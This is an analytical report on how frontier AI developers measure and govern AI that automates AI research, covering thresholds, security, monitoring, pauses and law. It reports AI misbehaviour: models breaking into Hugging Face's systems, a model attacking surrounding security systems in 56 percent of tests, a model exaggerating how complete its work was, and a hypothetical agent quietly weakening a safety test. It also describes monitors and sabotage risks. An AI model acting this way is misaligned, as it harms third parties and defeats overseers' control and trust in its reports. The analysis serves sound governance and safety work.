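A company can also ask who made the important discoveries. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic credited that model's above-trend gains to advances by human researchers. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If a researcher has an idea and agents run the experiments that prove it in a week instead of two months, AI has sped up a discovery that is credited to a human. To measure that speedup, the company would have to estimate when the same people would have made the discovery without AI.

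Another check is to add up AI's contributions and see whether they could be large enough. On METR's figures, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August. Under Amdahl's law, doing that work instantly would make research at most 1.35 times as fast and overall progress less than 1.2 times as fast, compared with the 1.7 times implied by METR's figures. Under Tadepalli's more generous assumption about how easily tasks can substitute for one another, the limit for overall progress is about 1.6 times, and only if AI labour is practically unlimited.

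So the work that Claude leads probably can't account for the whole effect. Either METR's 80 percent figure is too high, or AI also helps a great deal with work that people lead, which is plausible given how much code it writes. The comparison is rough because the index and the share of work measure different things, but a company with better data could do the same calculation for each kind of research.

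The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment in which a company randomly chose some projects to go without the newest model for a few months and compared their progress with the rest. The company would risk falling behind its competitors, and the comparison would be imperfect because the projects without the model would still run on code that AI had written. The experiment would also measure only individual projects, and speeding those up may not speed up the company as a whole.

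A cheaper test is to train small models on the same chips, some with last year's methods and some with this year's. The difference shows how much the algorithms have improved, separately from computing power. In its review of the February report, METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs as signs that might appear earlier than a finished model.

### What the latest reports conclude

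| Assessed | Date | Conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Can't automate entry-level research | Survey of 16 employees |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Threshold not crossed | Daily use by staff, CoBench, capability index |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Threshold not crossed, with some uncertainty | Assessment of the released model |
| Anthropic's research as a whole | November 2026 | Threshold met | Overall pace and expected future models |
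| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High for self-improvement | OpenAI's tests for the High level |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Below High | OpenAI's tests for the High level |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Below both levels | Google's own tests |

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos apply to Fable too.

For Mythos 5.1, the most important evidence was that the company's own researchers had used the model heavily and didn't think it was close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. They found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored key instructions. Their judgment addresses the same question as the survey less formally, but it draws on far more experience with the model. It is reasonable evidence about replacement, where the gap may be obvious to anyone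 who works with the model every day, but weak evidence about pace.

Anthropic found no sustained doubling of pace caused by AI, but warned that its measures lag, making a very recent acceleration hard to detect. Ten weeks later, it announced that it had met the threshold. METR's estimate covers the whole period since October 2025, so the acceleration may well have been under way when Anthropic wrote the September card. METR had also tested the model for that card over ten business days, using scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own, but METR stated that it was collecting evidence about research ability, not verifying compliance with any threshold.

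Critics found the November conclusion about Mythos 5.2 harder to accept. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons and misalignment but objects to the November conclusion, because METR had just reported that research at Anthropic was moving almost twice as fast. He describes the company's threshold decisions in general as "a function of vibes", meaning that it collects a lot of data and then goes by its overall impression. This fairly describes how Anthropic judges whether a model can replace its researchers. He is less fair about the pace data, which cover the company as a whole and can't show which of its models caused the speedup.

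Tests of released models can also miss a developer's most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model. An unreleased model can speed up research as much as a released one. METR saw some data on Anthropic's unreleased models but, according to Lorica, didn't have unrestricted access to them.

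OpenAI's conclusion is simpler because its High level applies to a single model. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company placed Astra at that level and the cheaper Sol below it. OpenAI also tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch index. Its report on the two models lists separate tests for the High and Critical levels for biological weapons. For self-improvement, it lists tests for High and some additional assessments, but no set of tests for Critical, which fits the complaint that nobody knows how to measure a superhuman research scientist. The evidence that Astra is below Critical is therefore less specific than the evidence that it is at High.

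Outside evaluations of OpenAI's models have mostly covered other questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated the model's alignment, and that the institute also examined how easily others could monitor it. Those results are relevant to the loss of oversight, but they don't show how much the model speeds up research. No outside group has published an assessment of OpenAI's research pace comparable to the one from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

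Google tests its models in four areas of risk, one of which is machine-learning research. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied the September 2025 version of the framework and found that the model had reached none of the framework's critical levels. Google has since released Gemini 4, and a year-old result for a weaker model is poor evidence about the newer model.

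## What crossing the threshold requires

When a model crosses the threshold for biological weapons, the developer mainly has to stop users from getting dangerous advice. Automated AI research requires several kinds of protection because it could cause harm in several ways. Strong security keeps a thief from using the model to build a more dangerous one. Monitoring and an affirmative case (a written argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low) address the risk that agents might sabotage the company's work. If models improve faster than the developer can test them, it has to slow down or test faster. To keep customers from using the model to improve other models, the developer would have to limit what they can ask for.

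### Security against theft

A thief with enough chips can improve a stolen research model, so its test scores understate its value. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that could automate an entry-level researcher's work (AI R&D-4) needed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which protects against thieves who don't work for a state. A model that could dramatically accelerate progress (AI R&D-5) needed at least ASL-4, which protects against theft by states, and Anthropic thought it might need something stronger. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security roughly equivalent to RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) at its acceleration level and SL4 at its automation level.

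At its High level for self-improvement, OpenAI requires security controls that include strict limits on who can access the weights, approval by more than one person for changes to critical systems, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. It requires the same controls at the High level for biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI doesn't say what level of attacker these controls should stop, so outsiders can't easily compare them with a RAND level.

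In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model crosses the research threshold make a strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model would make anyone, even someone backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security of about SL4. That may be too low, because a model that could do most of a leading company's research would be an obvious target for a state's top-priority operations, which only SL5 is meant to stop.

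Anthropic would let the level of security depend on who is likely to try to steal the weights. Developers in a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to guard their weights against each other, which would make security cheaper. But if the regime broke down, they would need protection that takes years to build.

Security also has to be in place before a model crosses the threshold, because a developer can add a filter soon after a bad test result but can't undo an earlier theft of the model. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to meet its ASL-3 security standard, or come close, by the time a model reached an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do two-to-eight-hour software tasks.

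### Whether theft matters at the lower threshold

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Until then, the only insiders the standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. After the change, it did not cover any sophisticated insiders, or any insiders a state had compromised.

Anthropic gave a different reason for the change for each threat. For biological weapons, it said the danger was that many people would get access to a model without safeguards, and a jailbreak that works on every request was more likely than theft to cause this. At AI R&D-4, it said the main danger was sabotage by AI systems rather than theft.

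The explanation makes it less clear why AI R&D-4 called for a security standard. Some of the standard's controls, such as limits on access, would also hinder a misbehaving agent, but the affirmative case was the safeguard that addressed sabotage directly.

The change also fits poorly with the argument about upper bounds, because theft is one of the main ways such a bound can fail. ASL-3 does not cover theft by states, which could do the most with a stolen research model.

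Anthropic's best defence is that automating entry-level work wouldn't speed up research much, and that a state can hire junior researchers anyway. But a small state programme that stole the model would gain far more from it than a large company would, and could keep training it until it reached the higher threshold.

A developer can therefore reasonably leave theft aside at the lower threshold only if it can tell when a model is approaching the higher one and has security against theft by states ready by then. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached even the lower threshold.

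### Protections inside the company

Below the threshold, a developer argues that its model isn't capable of serious harm. An affirmative case has to show that a capable model won't cause harm, or that the company would catch it in time. Anthropic required an affirmative case at AI R&D-4 and expected to require one at AI R&D-5. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them, using evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment and the company's monitoring.

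The 2026 policy recommends a similar requirement for the whole industry. For its sabotage category, Anthropic accepts that the first such cases may be simple and rely mostly on what models can't do. Later cases would need evidence that models don't tend to deceive people, limits on what each model can change, and human or automated review of its code. Agents may have produced much of this evidence, which would weaken the case.

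Anthropic's plan for itself is more concrete. The company will log its AI development work, regularly assess its models' alignment, and test whether its auditors would notice a model with hidden problems. It also wants its staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined.

The 2026 recommendations cover the most sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic's 2025 rule excluded. Under the recommendations, a developer over the research threshold should show that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access couldn't get significant help towards a catastrophe. This addresses the danger from insiders with research agents better than the narrower 2025 rule did, but that rule was binding on Anthropic and this is only a recommendation.

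OpenAI requires less at its High level for self-improvement, where security controls are the only safeguard it lists. At the High level for cyberattacks, it also requires safeguards against misaligned models before any large-scale internal deployment. Research agents pose much the same danger inside the company, so the difference is hard to explain. OpenAI does suggest requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model at the High level in any category can also work independently for long periods, which would cover most research agents.

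TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Clymer and colleagues set their threshold for loss of oversight at the point where agents do about a third of the work. At the reported ratio, OpenAI would have passed that threshold if an agent-workday was worth more than about a sixth of a human workday. OpenAI didn't place a model at the High level until three months later.

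OpenAI may also ask third parties to test its safeguards, particularly for models above the High level. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a model over the research threshold and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The reviewers see everything except what the law requires Anthropic to withhold. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they are asked to publish their comments within 30 days.

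Anthropic also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has already analysed. This matters because unreleased models do much of the research. But if progress is running at twice its historical rate, a sixfold safety margin lasts about 90 days, so a third of that time could pass before the analysis is published.

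| Policy and threshold | Protection against theft | Protection against loss of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-4 | ASL-3, against non-state thieves | Affirmative case |
| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-5 | At least ASL-4, against states | Affirmative case expected |
| Anthropic 2026, its own plan | Ambitious research projects on security | Logs of development work, alignment assessments, outside review |
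| Anthropic 2026, advice to the industry | About RAND SL4 | Strong argument that neither AI nor insiders will cause a catastrophe |
| OpenAI 2025, High | OpenAI's High security controls | None specific to self-improvement |
| OpenAI 2025, Critical | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |
| Google DeepMind 2025, acceleration | About RAND SL3 | Safety review of large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind 2025, automation | About RAND SL4 | Safety review of large-scale internal use |

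### From requirements to recommendations

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced this promise with a company plan, a set of recommendations for the whole industry, and a few commitments that depend on competitors. For example, the earlier policy required security against state attackers for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic now recommends that level of security for the whole industry, but its own plan is to run research projects on how to reach it.

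Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

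A pause by Anthropic makes the world less safe only if it increases the risk from other developers by more than the risk it removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and everyone else's add four. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from five points to four. The total rises above five only if the others' risk grows by more than one point, for example because they lose the benefit of Anthropic's research or feel less pressure to be careful.

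Once a model can automate research, there is more to gain by stopping, because the model is more dangerous, but also more to lose, because it may be the best tool for alignment research. Anthropic's argument is plausible, but it needs at least a rough comparison of the gain and the loss, which the policy doesn't contain.

The new commitments on delay apply only in certain circumstances:

| | Every close competitor has strong safeguards | At least one doesn't, or Anthropic can't tell |
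|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
| A competitor is close | Delay until its safeguards are at least as good | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic's commitment does not cover the situation a race would produce, which was probably the situation in late 2026. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold, OpenAI was placing its own model at the High level for self-improvement, so Anthropic could hardly have had "clear evidence" that no competitor was close. After OpenAI's incidents that summer, Anthropic would also have had trouble showing that every competitor's safeguards were strong. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its leaders.

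Opponents of the change have a good case. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, but Anthropic's new commitments no longer apply in that situation. Every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. Each company also has to judge its rivals from outside, and it has an obvious interest in finding them careless. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* describes Anthropic as having pledged to pause and then "walked it back".

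An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the old promise was unbreakable, but a weaker one to people who accepted that Anthropic could break it and valued it because doing so would be embarrassing.

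If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model mainly because competitors are doing the same, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that elects part of the board) must still approve the risk report. The company must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. These rules make the decision more visible but do not prohibit it.

OpenAI has had a narrower clause of this kind since 2025. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must say so publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The minimum set by that last condition falls if the other developer weakens its safeguards.

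### How OpenAI's halt rule worked for Astra

If a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement, OpenAI's rule requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI has not yet had to apply the rule to self-improvement, but the same rule covers cyberattacks, and its model Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in 2026.

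OpenAI's first pause came before any decision about the threshold. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says that for two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

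On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused only the internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

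By then OpenAI had isolated the systems that run model-written code and cut more of them off from the internet. It had also added a monitoring system that checks models' internal activity, reasoning and actions, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and should stop the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A fixed set of chips can therefore do about 17 percent less work, which is a small loss for a company whose agents have greatly sped up its research.

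OpenAI also trained Astra to behave better. In a test of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first, and then to extend access to more people working on defence.

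Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is unclear. It acted when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, as an if-then policy should, and accepted real delays. But it never stopped all development of Astra, and its framework contained no standard for Critical safeguards when the model approached that level. OpenAI worked out a standard for this model in a few weeks, then decided that the standard had been met. The framework allows this because it requires development to halt only until OpenAI specifies the safeguards. A stricter rule would require OpenAI to publish the safeguards before any model came close to the Critical level, and to have someone else check them.

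Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it saw no need for a similar pause because its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require one. Both companies were slowing some releases, but neither was stopping.

The same approach would work less well for self-improvement. OpenAI could withhold Astra's best hacking skills from most customers and still sell the model, but withholding research ability from them would not remove the main danger, because the company itself would be using the model to build the next one. A company can also demonstrate hacking ability by having the model break into a test system, as OpenAI did with a hardened browser, but no comparable demonstration exists for a superhuman research scientist.

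A pause meant to stop self-improvement would have to cover the agents' research on training methods as well as large training runs. During August, OpenAI held back its large training runs but continued smaller ones. That is sensible if the worry is a single dangerous model, but much of the gain from automated research comes from better algorithms, which agents find in small experiments. A company that paused only its large runs could come back three weeks later with much better training methods, and its next large run would then improve its models by more than the last safety tests allowed for.

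### Proposals to pause or slow down

Forethought's rule is to pause once the pace of software progress doubles, unless strong protections are in place. This is closer to what the argument about upper bounds calls for, because it depends on speed. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI may already have brought the company to that point. By the earlier calculation, if the pace of overall progress has doubled, software is improving about 2.7 times as fast as before. METR attributes a fifth of the acceleration to causes other than AI, which leaves AI making software progress about twice as fast as it would otherwise be. The estimate is very uncertain, but under Forethought's rule the company would now have to show that its protections are strong or pause.

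Such a pause could last more than two years if Clymer and colleagues are right about how long safety practices take to prepare. OpenAI's longest pause in 2026 lasted weeks. A developer that hasn't prepared will therefore be tempted to decide that the safety practices it can put in place in a few weeks are enough.

A milder option is to pause only when testing falls behind. In the earlier example, a developer tests after every fourfold gain in effective compute, has a sixfold margin and needs a month for each round. If progress runs at twice the historical rate, testing takes about nine days longer than the margin lasts. If the developer stopped improving its models for those nine days in each 80-day cycle, the tests would keep up, and progress would still average almost 1.8 times the historical rate. At five times the historical rate, the developer would have to stop for about 22 days in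 every 50, and progress would average about 2.8 times the historical rate.

This would be much less disruptive than an open-ended halt, and it would directly address the problem of tests that arrive too late. But it assumes that a month of testing will remain enough however capable the models become, which is doubtful. It would do nothing about theft, and it would help with loss of oversight only if people used the time to check the agents' work.

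OpenAI has started to argue for shared rules. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he expects and hopes for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the industry agrees on safety standards, according to TechRepublic. OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. The leading companies have also signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios calls "pacing" a more anodyne term than "pausing", and pacing commits a company to less.

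In a September 2026 post, OpenAI said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's proposal for US-led international technical standards. These could cover how to measure both progress towards self-improvement and the amount of autonomous research inside a company, which kinds of automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. Each government would decide whether to make the standards law, and they would not be licences or approval requirements.

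These measurements could still help solve the collective action problem. Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on knowing how capable its competitors' models are and how well those competitors protect them, which at present it mostly has to guess. If every company reported its pace of progress and its use of research agents in the same way, each would find it harder to justify continuing by citing a rival's imagined progress. Reporting wouldn't make a company stop, though, and a company that expected the figures to count against it might resist publishing them.

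On 30 November, OpenAI went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories would agree on these limits and require safeguards before each step up. This resembles a capability threshold that applies to the whole industry. It would have the same measurement problems described earlier, since a company would have to know where a step ended to stop there. If automated research shortened each step to weeks, the companies would also need to agree on the safeguards for several steps in advance.

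Governments have begun to use similar reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, also warns that automated research could outpace testing and safeguards.

### What the law requires

The law mostly requires developers to write down how they manage these risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control and lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. Signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk and must not proceed if a model exceeds them, so the Code gives legal weight to thresholds they choose themselves.

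California's SB 53 deals more directly with internal use. A large developer's published framework must cover catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. If progress runs at twice its historical rate, a sixfold safety margin also lasts three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state sets a level of research ability at which development must stop.

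OpenAI covers its legal obligations under the California law and the EU Code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its Preparedness Framework, a separate document that contains the self-improvement thresholds, also includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. Either company can therefore change some of its voluntary commitments without breaking the law, as long as it keeps the commitments in its legal documents.

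The Hugging Face break-in exposed gaps in the reporting rules. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. If a research agent quietly weakened a safety test, the damage would probably be less visible than a break-in at another company, so regulators would be even less likely to hear about it.
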